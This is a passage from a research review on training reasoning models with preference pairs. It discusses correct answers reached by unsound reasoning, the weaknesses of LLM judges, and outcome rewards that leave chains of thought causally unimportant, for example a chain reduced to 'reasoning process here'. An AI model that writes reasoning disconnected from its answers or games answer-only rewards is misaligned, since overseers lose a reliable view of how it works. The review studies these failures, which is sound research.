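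*Olmo 3* applied the idea to long chains of thought. Further training to imitate Qwen3 32B's chains made the model worse, so *Olmo 3* paired those chains with much weaker ones instead. Plain DPO on the same pairs lowered the accuracy of the model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). That model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and a mechanism for balancing the load had changed the main subnetwork for 54% of tokens. Turning the mechanism off reduced this to 5%, and DPO then improved helpfulness while preserving reasoning.

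A larger model usually gets more answers right and also explains them better, so none of these results can separate the quality of the reasoning from the correctness of the answer.

### All four combinations of answer labels

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues tried to separate the two. They paired Nemotron-4B's solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems in every combination of answer labels, including pairs that prefer a wrong solution to a right one. They then trained Nemotron-8B with DPO on each set of pairs. Before this training, Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% on mathematics.

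| Pairs (chosen-rejected) | Mathematics | Science and other technical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-incorrect | 73.0% | 57.3% |
| Correct-correct | between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.7% |
| Incorrect-incorrect | 71.9% | 57.1% |
| Incorrect-correct | between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.6% |

The usual correct-incorrect pairs did best, but they beat the worst set by only 1.1 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the learning signal lies in the reasoning process rather than the answer.

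The results support delta learning less than this suggests. Lee and colleagues don't describe ranking the two solutions in a pair with equal labels, so the better-reasoned one was presumably chosen only about half the time. Such a set has almost no average quality gap, so delta learning would predict almost no gain from it. In the incorrect-correct set, the chosen solutions were probably worse on average than the rejected ones, unless the wrong solutions were somehow better reasoned.

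A rough calculation suggests that most of the gain from correct-incorrect pairs may not depend on their direction. Suppose the effect of a set of pairs is the sum of a directional part, which changes sign when the pairs are reversed, and a common part, which doesn't. Correct-incorrect pairs gained 1.9 points and the reversed pairs gained at least 0.8. The common part is then at least (1.9 + 0.8)/2 = 1.35 points, and the directional part is at most (1.9 − 0.8)/2 = 0.55.

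Geng and colleagues ran a similar reversal and got a different result. Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.4 points on average when trained to prefer its own responses to a smaller model's, and lost 0.7 points when trained to prefer the reverse. The same calculation gives a directional part of 0.55 and a common part of −0.15. The common part needs explaining. The directional parts are close, but the models and benchmarks differ too much to draw any conclusion from that.

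Some of it may come from how Lee and colleagues picked their final models. They kept the best-performing checkpoint before the loss converged, and if they judged performance on the test benchmarks, every run would look slightly better than it was. DPO may also have lowered the probability of both solutions in many pairs and shifted it to other text that happened to be better. All the solutions came from a different model, so the student may have had better alternatives of its own. A random-order control with correct-incorrect pairs would help test these explanations.

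Work by Yao and others, cited by Geng and colleagues, offers some independent support for learning from wrong answers. Training on pairs of wrong answers improved models when the chosen answer was less wrong. But in that work someone had ranked the answers, so the better answer in each pair was known.

### Selecting pairs by judged quality

Lee and colleagues also measured reasoning quality directly. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-120b, rate each solution from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and averaged five ratings for each.

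| Dimension | What earns a high rating |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Uses the problem's own numbers and conditions and invents none |
| Strategy coherence | Follows a sensible plan for this kind of problem |
| Step coherence | Each step follows from the one before, without unjustified leaps |
| Computational precision | Has no errors in arithmetic, signs or algebra |
| Signal-to-noise | Has few digressions, repetitions or comments about the work itself |

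The clips solution with two cancelling errors should lose points for precision and step coherence despite ending in 72.

In this experiment, the chosen solutions came from s1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, and the rejected ones from the 3-billion-parameter version. The full set had 16,500 pairs. Lee and colleagues trained on the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in each dimension. On harder mathematics problems, training on the full set gave a score of 60%, and training on the sets of 5,000 came within 0.65 points of that. Even 1,000 pairs raised the score by up to 2.3 points. Step coherence, the dimension closest to soundness, was the most consistently useful for choosing pairs.

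The experiment did not include a random set of 5,000 pairs for comparison, however. DPO may need no more than 5,000 pairs of this kind, in which case the ratings contributed little. Also, s1-32B scores 92.6% on MATH and s1-3B scores 61.0%, so in many pairs with a large quality gap, one answer is probably right and the other wrong. The experiment shows that a judge can pick a useful small dataset, but not that it can pick the better of two correct solutions.

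A related experiment varied the model that wrote the chosen solutions and kept s1-3B for the rejected ones. Moving from s1-7B to Nemotron-49B widened the average gap in step coherence from 0.96 to 2.08. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but science and coding scores rose steadily. These gains are hard to attribute to the wider gap alone, because the chosen solutions also improved.

### Training on questions the model always solves

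The cleanest test so far uses only correct solutions. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) sampled eight solutions to each GSM8K training question from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and kept the 2,302 questions on which all eight were correct. GRPO would get no signal from these groups. Hiss and colleagues ranked the solutions in each group by quality, then trained with DPO, using the top solution as the preferred response and the bottom one as the rejected response.

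A judge can rank solutions that reach the same answer by comparing every pair, which takes 28 comparisons for eight solutions. A solution's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so one that beats five of the other seven scores 5/7, or about 0.71.

They used two judges, the model itself and the larger Qwen3-30B. They also tried a ranking that needs no judge, based on token-level entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

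$$H_t=-\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\log\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Here v runs over every possible next token. H is 0.69 if the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and 0.06 if it gives one of them 99%. The score is 1 divided by the average H over the solution, so solutions the model wrote with more certainty rank higher.

The table shows single-attempt accuracy on the GSM8K test set, estimated from eight samples per question. The last column shows results from the same experiment with the instruction-tuned version of the model.

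| How DPO pairs were ranked | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.8% | 84.3% |
| Random | 67.7% | |
| Model judges itself | 69.3% | 84.1% |
| Inverse entropy | 71.2% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-30B judges | 75.5% | 84.4% |

Ranking the solutions at random did not change the base model's score, so the 7.7-point gain with the strong judge depended on which solution in each pair was preferred. Lee and colleagues lacked this control, and its result supports the quality view. Imitating the right solutions without ranking them gave only 68.1%.

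It is less clear what kind of quality the model learned. The questions were easy enough for a small model to solve eight times out of eight, so the solutions may have differed more in clarity and layout than in logic. The base model already solved 93.3% of test questions at least once in eight attempts, and training on the strong judge's pairs raised this only to 94.9%, so training mostly made the model more reliable on questions it could already solve. Some of the base model's failures may come from rambling or badly formatted answers, since it has had no training in following instructions.

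The instruction-tuned model's results support that reading. It gained 0.1 points with the strong judge's pairs and lost 2.2 points with inverse entropy. Hiss and colleagues note that instruction tuning already lowers entropy, so lowering it further may only exaggerate an existing tendency. But correct-incorrect pairs from harder questions added just 0.6 points for this model, so there may have been little left to gain from any pairs. Most models trained with DPO in practice have already been instruction-tuned, so this model's results are the more relevant ones.

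### Reliability of judges and entropy

Hiss and colleagues measured how closely the rankings agreed by computing rank correlations within each question, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| Rankings compared | GSM8K | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Strong judge and inverse entropy | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Strong judge and self-judge | −0.20 | 0.15 |

On GSM8K, the small model tended to give higher rankings to solutions that the stronger model ranked lower. DPO still gained 1.5 points with the small model's pairs, even though they should have been harmful. The most likely reason they did no harm is that DPO learned very little from them, since the margin between chosen and rejected solutions stayed near zero during training. With the self-judge, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 55.4% under a second training method, which uses the whole ranking.

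That method combines a ranking penalty with imitation of the top solution. If q is a solution's quality score and p is its average log-probability per token, the loss is

$$\lambda\sum_{(a,b)}\max(0,\,p_b-p_a)\,\sigma(q_a-q_b)-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\mid x).$$

The sum covers every pair of solutions a and b in which a ranks higher than b. It is positive when the model assigns a higher likelihood to the lower-ranked solution in at least one pair, and λ sets its weight.

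This method did much better on the arithmetic task of long sums such as 381 − 706 − 602 + 383. The base model solved 10.6% of the test sums. After training on sums that it always solved, it reached 29.3% with entropy ranking and 21.2% with self-judging. Imitating all the correct solutions gave 19.4%, while DPO gave 16.3% with entropy ranking and 14.0% with self-judging. When the training sums were even easier, entropy ranking (22.4%) beat the strong judge (19.7%).

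There are no results for random ranking on the arithmetic task, so part of the advantage could come from the loss function. Tests on harder sums also suggest that comparing solutions mattered less than copying the best one. Removing the imitation term lowered accuracy from 39.8% to 6.7%, while removing the ranking term lowered it by about a point. Hiss and colleagues note that this may not hold for saturated questions.

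An experiment in their appendix compared two ways of choosing which correct solution to pair with which incorrect one. On problems that the base model solved in at most a quarter of its attempts, they either paired solutions at random or paired the correct solution that the self-judge ranked highest with the incorrect one it ranked lowest. After DPO, the model scored 29.6% with random pairs and 34.9% with self-judged pairs. Random pairs stopped helping halfway through training, while self-judged pairs helped until about three quarters of the way through. The selection changed both sides of each pair, so the gain could come from better correct solutions, worse incorrect ones, or both. Still, even a weak judge was useful here, which suggests that standard recipes would train better models if they didn't pair solutions at random.

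Neither ranking tests whether the reasoning is sound. The strong judge is only another model, and it may agree with entropy because both rank tidy text higher. The entropy score is also an average over all the tokens in a solution, most of which are routine. One wrong number that the model was unsure of, with an entropy of 0.69, adds only 0.007 to the average of a 100-token solution. If the model is confident that half of 48 is 36, the error adds almost nothing.

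### A reward model for right solutions

Comparing every pair of solutions with a large judge is slow, so Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a smaller model to rank them. They collected chains of thought from several families of reasoning models and kept only those with right answers, so the scorer couldn't learn to predict whether an answer was right. An outcome reward model is trained to make that prediction, and it prefers one right solution to another only because its predictions are imperfect.

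Long chains often contain approaches that the model abandons before starting again. To handle this, Zhang and colleagues split each chain into steps and have a language model identify which earlier steps each one builds on, producing a graph with branches. A judge then compares two chains, using a summary of the whole graph to assess organisation and the full text of the main path to assess the individual steps. A mistake on an abandoned branch therefore counts less against a chain than one on the path to the answer.

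The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, assesses efficiency and effectiveness separately at each of these levels, then combines the four verdicts into one preference. Because judges often favour whichever text comes first, it is given each pair in both orders. Keeping only the consistent preferences left Zhang and colleagues with about 103,000 training pairs. They used these pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the Bradley-Terry loss, so the model could learn from differences in quality between correct solutions.

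In the best cases, selecting solutions with the scorer raised results by 19.3%, and adding its score to reinforcement learning raised them by 3.9%. The judge assesses brevity and validity separately, but the final preference combines them, so a concise but weaker argument could outrank a careful one.

### Steps that right solutions share

A group of correct solutions also contains information that no single solution does. In *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that sound solutions to a problem all include the same few key facts or inferences, called decision pivots. In the clips problem, the pivots might be that Natalia sold 24 clips in May and that the total is 48 + 24. The solution with cancelling errors reaches 72 but includes neither pivot.

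The method samples several solutions and keeps the correct ones. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on the task, merges these into a short solution built around what they have in common. The short solution becomes the chosen side of each pair, and the individual correct solutions become the rejected sides. Because both sides of every pair are correct, the method can be used on saturated questions.

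Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy rose from 42.0% to 50.4% on the logic test LogiQA, from 15.9% to 28.6% on medical exam questions, and from 63.6% to 69.2% on MATH-500. The medical score started below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, so some of that gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format.

Cho and colleagues also used pivots to rank ordinary solutions. If P(r) is the set of pivots in solution r and P* is the set in the merged solution, the score is essentially

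$$\frac{2\,|P(r)\cap P^*|}{|P(r)|+|P^*|}.$$

A solution with two of three pivots and no others scores 2 × 2/(2 + 3) = 0.8. DPO on pairs selected by this score reached 46.6% on LogiQA and 68.0% on MATH-500, compared with 46.9% and 67.7% for pairs selected by ROSCOE, an older set of measures of coherence and fluency. Pivots were therefore no better than a general measure for ranking existing solutions, and most of the method's advantage comes from rewriting.

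The assumption that right solutions mention the pivots and wrong ones miss them also needs more testing. People marked the pivots for 500 questions, and at least one of ten samples from the smallest model mentioned them 87% of the time. Many right solutions could still miss them, and the result doesn't show that wrong solutions do. If most right solutions use the same invalid shortcut, the merged solution will probably keep it. When no sample is right, the method shows the model the answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it, which makes invalid reasoning more likely.

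### Steps that make the right action more likely

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoME*, rank right solutions by how much each part contributes. Their models operate phone apps. Before each action, the model describes the screen, plans the next subtask and decides what to do. For each of these three stages, separate reward models estimate the probability p of the correct action with and without that stage. The information gain of stage e is

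$$\text{IG}_e=\log\frac{p(\text{correct action}\mid\text{stages }1,\dots,e)}{p(\text{correct action}\mid\text{stages }1,\dots,e-1)}.$$

The gains add up to the logarithm of the total change in probability, so the total alone can hide a bad stage. Consider two invented chains that both lead to the correct action:

| | Before | Screen | Plan | Decision | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
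| Chain B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.39 |

In chain B, the plan made the correct action less likely, and the decision made up for it. Liu and colleagues therefore also check whether every stage has a positive gain. When all ten sampled chains are right, they take those that pass the check and choose the one with the highest total, weighted by the accuracy of the action. They reject the one with the lowest total among those that fail. Chain A would be eligible as the chosen chain and chain B as the rejected one.

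On AITZ, a set of phone tasks, adding these correct-correct pairs to the correct-incorrect ones raised accuracy from 65.9% to 67.0%. On a second set, AMEX, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 72.6%. The added pairs also enlarged the training set, which may explain some of the gain. When the training set also included pairs that prefer the dataset's own reference chain to a wrong sampled one, adding the correct-correct pairs raised accuracy on AITZ (64.1% to 66.0%) but lowered it on AMEX (71.1% to 70.0%), so any benefit holds only under some conditions. The method as a whole beat DPO with a rule-based reward by 1.6 points on AITZ and 2.4 on AMEX.

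Information gain has the same weakness as rollouts, because a false description of the screen would receive a positive gain if it happened to suggest the correct button.

### Length as a tie-breaker

Length is the easiest way to rank correct solutions, because it needs no judge and almost never produces a tie. Shorter solutions also take less compute to generate, which is reason enough to prefer the shorter of two equally sound solutions.

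The pivot method trains a model to prefer a short correct solution to longer correct ones. After training, the model's outputs averaged 750 tokens, 37% fewer than the 1,184 of a model trained on its own unfiltered reasoning, and accuracy also rose. But Cho and colleagues selected the short solutions for their content, and shortness alone evidently doesn't explain the gain. PathFinder, another method in their comparison, led to nearly the same length (762 tokens) but scored 46.8% on LogiQA with DPO, compared with 50.4% for the pivot method.

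In the ratings by Lee and colleagues, selecting for concision also mostly picks different pairs than selecting for factuality, the correct use of the problem's facts. Of the 1,000 pairs with the largest gaps in signal-to-noise, their measure of concision, only 28% were also among the top 1,000 for factuality. For strategy and step coherence, the overlap was 87%.

In the clips problem, "Half of 48 is 24. 48 + 24 = 72" and "Half of 48 is 36. 36 + 36 = 72" have the same length, so preferring the shorter solution can't separate the sound one from the unsound one. That rule would also rank a sound solution that checks its result below both, and a bare "72" above all three. DPO can push a consistent difference well past its examples, as it did with bold headings, so pairs that always prefer the shorter solution could teach a model to skip the steps that justify its answer. It is safer to compare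 lengths only after a judge has found both solutions sound.

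## How often a right answer rests on wrong reasoning

Ties among right solutions do little harm if nearly all right answers come from sound chains. But if a third come from unsound chains, random pairing puts an unsound chain on the chosen side a third of the time. Published estimates of the unsound share range from about 1% to nearly 70%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers count as unsound and in the kind of question they use.

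### Competition mathematics, checked by hand

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed count of right answers reached by unsound reasoning in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, using rewards for correct final answers alone, then sampled four solutions to each of 170 problems from MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench. Four annotators with advanced training in mathematics read the solutions and judged 152 of the 403 with right answers (38%) to be unsound.

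Mang and colleagues sorted the flaws into six kinds:

| Kind of flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected condition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Confused working, after which the right value suddenly appears | 21 |
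| Unverified assumption | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these flaws are much more serious than others. One more line would fix the solution that divides by x, but the one that cancels sixes needs a different method. Neglected conditions and irrelevant errors, arguably the two mildest kinds, make up 49 of the 131 cases in the table. Without them, the unsound share would fall to between a fifth and a quarter.

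Some coincidences come from the way competitions ask for answers. A problem may require solvers to find a probability m/n but report only the sum m + n. In one case the right probability was 7/22 and the model's faulty analysis gave 9/20, but both sums are 29.

The unsound share also depends on difficulty. Across solutions from this model and a second one that Mang and colleagues trained differently, the annotators found unsound reasoning behind 14% of right answers on MATH-500, 41% on AIME, 45% on AMC and 53% on OlympiadBench. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend in human-checked solutions from older models. The paper also found that the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B had a higher unsound share on AIME problems than a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, because Llama skipped steps and made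 logical errors more often.

Stronger models make these mistakes too. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which every right answer from their small model had rested on unsound reasoning, and collected one solution per question from each of four leading models of 2025. Human readers rejected the reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. In one typical failure, two models noticed that a last digit repeated and claimed without proof that it always would. Because of how they were selected, these questions are unusually prone to such shortcuts, so the rates are poor estimates for ordinary questions. The readers also found o4-mini's solutions hard to assess because they were so terse.

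Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a more reassuring manual check in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They took the GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts and read every chain that reached the right answer. The base model produced at least one sound chain for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the model trained on answer rewards did so for 23 of 25. On hard AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model.

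This check measures whether a model can solve a problem soundly at least once, which is a much easier standard to meet. With 128 attempts per GSM8K problem, a success rate below 5% allows up to six chains with the right answer. If each of the six had only a 30% chance of being sound, at least one would be sound 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶). A large share of the chains with right answers could therefore still be unsound, which matters because preference pairs are built from individual chains.

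### Frontier models on hard physics

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one numbered solution to each of 79 physics questions, giving 237 solutions in total. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, which was designed to be hard for frontier models. The researchers left out multiple-choice questions to make lucky guesses less likely.

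Physicists looked for the first false step, if any, in 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models did the same for all 237 by debate. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step, but only two (1.3%) lacked a valid argument for the answer.

In eight of the other 22, the model made the error while exploring an approach or corrected it before the end. Seven had a false side remark, and seven had a numerical or algebraic slip that didn't affect the requested answer.

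One of the two lucky answers concerned a model of a violin. The question asked which quantity changes when a player fits a mute to the bridge, and in which direction. The correct quantity was a resonance frequency, but the solution explained why an amplitude would go down. The mute's added mass also lowers the frequency, so "down" was right. The other question asked how many eigenvalues in a physical theory lie below 14. The solution wrongly treated two of them as equal, but they are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still correct.

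Two cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could be as high as 5%. The physicists and the language models agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author had to decide the label for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions. Knowing the right answers may also have made it easier to miss subtle errors in solutions that reached them.

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports similar results for mathematics, although its reviewers were a panel of language models. The panel looked for defects in Nemotron 3 Super's solutions to AIME 2026 problems. Solutions with right answers averaged 0.99 defects, of which 0.17 were fatal, while those with wrong answers averaged 4.86, of which 2.31 were fatal. So at most about one in six solutions with right answers had a fatal defect.

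### Judging which of two responses is better

A right answer is weaker evidence of good reasoning when there are only two possible answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that read two responses, write a critique and pick the better one. Developers often train such judges with a reward that depends only on whether the judge picks the response people preferred.

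On MATH-500, Wang and colleagues found that right answers almost never came with invalid reasoning. On HelpSteer3, a set of response pairs with human critiques, flawed critiques were common even when the judge chose correctly: 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. In one example, a judge comparing two explanations of the French Revolution called both factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. The first was better, but according to the human critique, this was because the second contained historical errors.

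These percentages may be too high. Wang and colleagues counted a critique as sound if its main points overlapped enough with those of the human critique, so a valid critique that made different points could count as flawed. This method agreed with their hand labels on 92% of the 49 critiques they checked.

The finding matters for anyone who uses a judge to rank solutions that share an answer. If the judge was trained with rewards only for its verdicts, those rewards have the same problem as answer labels, because they can't distinguish sound reasoning from faulty reasoning that reaches the same verdict.

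### Guessing and remembering

A simple model shows how much the number of possible answers matters. Suppose a share s of chains is sound and always reaches the right answer, and each unsound chain reaches it with probability g. The unsound share of right answers is then

$$f=\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s+(1-s)\,g}.$$

The table compares a model that usually reasons soundly with one that seldom does. The 30% in the last row is an invented figure.

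| How unsound chains reach the answer | 60% of chains sound | 10% of chains sound |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing between two options | 25% | 82% |
| Guessing among four options | 14% | 69% |
| Guessing a whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.07% | 0.9% |
| Whole number, but a shortcut finds it 30% of the time | 17% | 73% |

On a two-option question, guessing alone produces many right answers with unsound reasoning, especially if the question is hard. Multiple-choice questions with more options have a milder form of the same problem. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) describes models that write down the structure of a molecule incorrectly and still pick the right option on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a blind guess is rarely right, so blind guessing can't explain why 41% of the right AIME answers in the count by Mang and colleagues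 had unsound reasoning.

The researchers made the model give a final answer with no reasoning and looked at the 64 answers it considered most likely. Depending on the problem set, these included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems. They included it for 83% of problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other kinds of flaw. For an AIME problem, 64 random guesses would include the right answer 6.4% of the time.

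Mang and colleagues think that the model partly remembers answers from its pretraining data and gives those answers when a derivation fails. They doubt that the problems were simply easy, because the model solved the hardest sets in fewer than 20% of its attempts even with a chain of thought. They also doubt that it estimated the answers, because it did about as well on OlympiadBench, where an answer can be a formula or a function.

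They acknowledge that this evidence is only a correlation. The model may also have estimated the answers in their examples rather than recalled them. For a problem with the answer 809, the candidates included 807, 808 and 810, which fits narrowing down a number as well as it fits recalling one. Repeating the test on problems written after the model's training data was collected would better distinguish estimation from recall.

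To guard against guessing, Yue and colleagues filtered the AIME problems before reading the chains. They dropped every problem that the base model answered correctly without reasoning only occasionally, in fewer than about 5% of attempts, which left 18 of the 30 problems. A similar filter could make preference data cleaner, since a right answer is better evidence of sound reasoning if the model can't reach it without reasoning.

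### What counts as unsound

The measured rate can depend as much on how a study defines flawed reasoning as on the questions it uses. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count a right solution as flawed if any step is logically invalid. Using the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge, they found that 20% to 40% of right solutions from three models were flawed. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scores the reasoning in 10,734 solutions and counts a solution as flawed if it scores below 0.8.

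| Source | Models | What counts as unsound | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | Three frontier models | No valid argument for the answer | 1.3% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Same solutions | Any false step | 16% |
| Ding and colleagues | Three open models, up to 70 billion parameters | Any invalid step, according to a judge | 20–40% |
| Mang and colleagues | One 4-billion-parameter model | Any of six kinds of flaw, according to human readers | 38% |
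| *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* | Three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters | A reasoning score below 0.8 | 50–69% |

The first two rows describe the same solutions, yet one rate is 12 times the other. The last row includes a rate of 55% for GSM8K, but human raters in the 2022 DeepMind study found errors in only 3.5% to 20% of GSM8K solutions with right answers. Newer models seem unlikely to reason so much worse about grade-school problems, so the threshold probably explains much of the difference.

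Studies also differ on whether a gap in an argument counts as an error. Yeadon and colleagues don't count an omitted proof or a plausible but unsupported claim. Neglected conditions, overgeneralizations and unverified assumptions make up more than half of Mang and colleagues' 131 cases, and many of these might not count as errors under Yeadon and colleagues' rule.

Repaired errors matter most for models that write long chains. *ReasoningFlow* found that in chains from two such models, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, more than 80% of the wrong steps were not used to derive the final answer. Mang and colleagues told their automatic judge to ignore errors that the solution corrects. Ding and colleagues, however, argue that relying on long self-correction is undesirable once a model can solve the problem directly, though their argument is partly about efficiency.

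For preference pairs, it is useful to ask whether a solution's remaining steps justify its answer once the errors are removed. Mang and colleagues give two solutions to one problem that differ in this way. In the problem, a point is reflected in the x-axis, moved up 2 and reflected in the y-axis. After six rounds of this process, it is at (−7, −1), and the problem asks where it started. One solution undoes the process only twice but treats this as all six rounds. Its answer is right because two rounds return any point to its starting place, a fact the solution never mentions. The other solution proves this fact and uses it correctly, then gives (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) while double-checking. The study counts both as false positives, but only the first fails to justify its answer.

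The definition also affects how much ranking right solutions by soundness can help. If a share f of them is unsound, a random pair has a 2f(1 − f) chance of containing one sound and one unsound solution. That is about 3% when f is 1.3%, 27% when f is 16%, and 47% when f is 38%. Solutions to the same problem often share a flaw, so the real figures are probably lower.

### Can judges measure soundness?

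Reading chains by hand is slow, so most large counts use a language model as the judge. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tests three judges for CoT-Pass@K, the measure that Wen and colleagues designed to exclude lucky answers. The test changes a number in the middle of a chain so that it no longer fits the surrounding steps, but keeps the final answer. The judges approved 92% to 98% of the altered chains, the same rate as before the change.

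The judges reacted much more strongly when the test changed only the final answer. Approval fell to 18% and 34% for two of them, but only to 71% for the third, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that the measure itself uses as its judge. When the wrong number ran through the whole chain, approval by the first two rose to 25% and 54%, even though the reasoning contained more errors. These judges seem to check the answer and whether the chain agrees with it more than they check the steps. This weakens the evidence from Wen and colleagues that answer rewards make chains sounder.

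Yeadon and colleagues saw a similar pattern with eight judges and naturally occurring errors. When they gave the judges the right answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions flagged rose by 30 percentage points. The share flagged among the 24 right-answer solutions with errors fell from about 52% to 44%, a change that could be due to chance. When they told seven of the judges that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the judges flagged such solutions 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer. Wang and colleagues had their judge compare each MATH-500 solution with a reference solution, so this bias may partly explain the very low rate of invalid reasoning they found.

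Judges can also be too strict. Ding and colleagues found that many models flag trivial faults such as an unsimplified fraction. In Mang and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only 9 of the 304 solutions that people considered unsound, but rejected 93 of the 555 that people accepted. A judge's estimate of how often reasoning is unsound could therefore be too low or too high, and people need to check a sample by hand to tell which.

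### What answer-only training does to the reasoning

Wen and colleagues found that training on answer rewards raised the share of right answers whose reasoning their judge approved. But when Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer rewards, its accuracy improved steadily while the share of its right answers that rested on unsound reasoning stayed near 30%.

The share of right answers that rest on unsound reasoning can stay constant even as a model's reasoning improves, because a better model solves more hard problems, where unsound reasoning is more common. Suppose 80% of a model's right answers are to easy problems and 20% are to hard ones, and the reasoning is unsound in 25% of the easy answers and 50% of the hard ones. Overall, 30% are unsound. After training, half the right answers might be to hard problems, and the unsound share might have fallen to 18% for easy problems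 and 42% for hard ones. The overall share is still 30%, although the reasoning has improved on both kinds of problem. Tracking a fixed set of problems, or reporting the rate by difficulty, would show whether this happened.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, ask whether the chain matters to the answer at all. Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the chain off after k tokens and makes the model answer immediately. If p_k is the probability that it then gives its original answer, and the full chain has T tokens,

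$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. A CIR near zero suggests the model had settled on its answer before it wrote the chain. But the score can also be low when the model finds the answer early in the chain and uses most of the chain to check it.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the chain. Yu and colleagues delete the stated answer and ask another model, GPT-4o mini, to follow the chain, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o mini gets the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

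Small models were trained with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, which includes puzzles, algebra and text manipulation. For Qwen2.5-3B, CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. One reasoning chain from a Llama model shrank to "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from the model's instructions.

Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer directly, to test whether the reasoning chains improved accuracy. On tasks where both measures ended low, direct answers were about as accurate as answers with a chain, and 5 points better on average. On the other tasks, answers with a chain were 18 points more accurate.

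These results can be consistent with the evidence that answer rewards make reasoning sounder, partly because neither CIR nor SR measures soundness. The reasoning "Half of 48 is 36. 36 + 36" leads readers to 72 whether or not they see the question, so it could score well on SR despite its two errors. A flawless explanation of an answer the model already knew would have a CIR near zero.

The averaging argument works only where sound chains reach the right answer more often than unsound ones, so it also predicts the difference between tasks. If a model can rotate a matrix correctly 80% of the time whatever it writes first, sound chains have no such advantage. But on hard mathematics, the model needs the written steps. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest MATH problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. On ReasoningGym, CIR and SR rose reliably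 only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

So answer rewards probably improve the reasoning when the model needs it to reach the answer, and otherwise allow it to get worse. Preference pairs based on answer labels should have the same weakness. But the models in this study had at most 7 billion parameters and wrote reasoning chains of up to 1,024 tokens. More tasks ended with a high SR at 7 billion parameters than at smaller sizes, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

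### Rewarding more than the answer

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to show the model a few good reasoning chains before reinforcement learning. For eight tasks on which CIR and SR had fallen close to zero, they had a stronger model, o3-mini, explain solutions step by step. Without these examples, SR ended below 0.1 and accuracy levelled off at around 30%. SR reached about 0.65 with 64 examples and 0.75 with 512. Accuracy rose to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

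The second remedy adds one of the measures to the reward:

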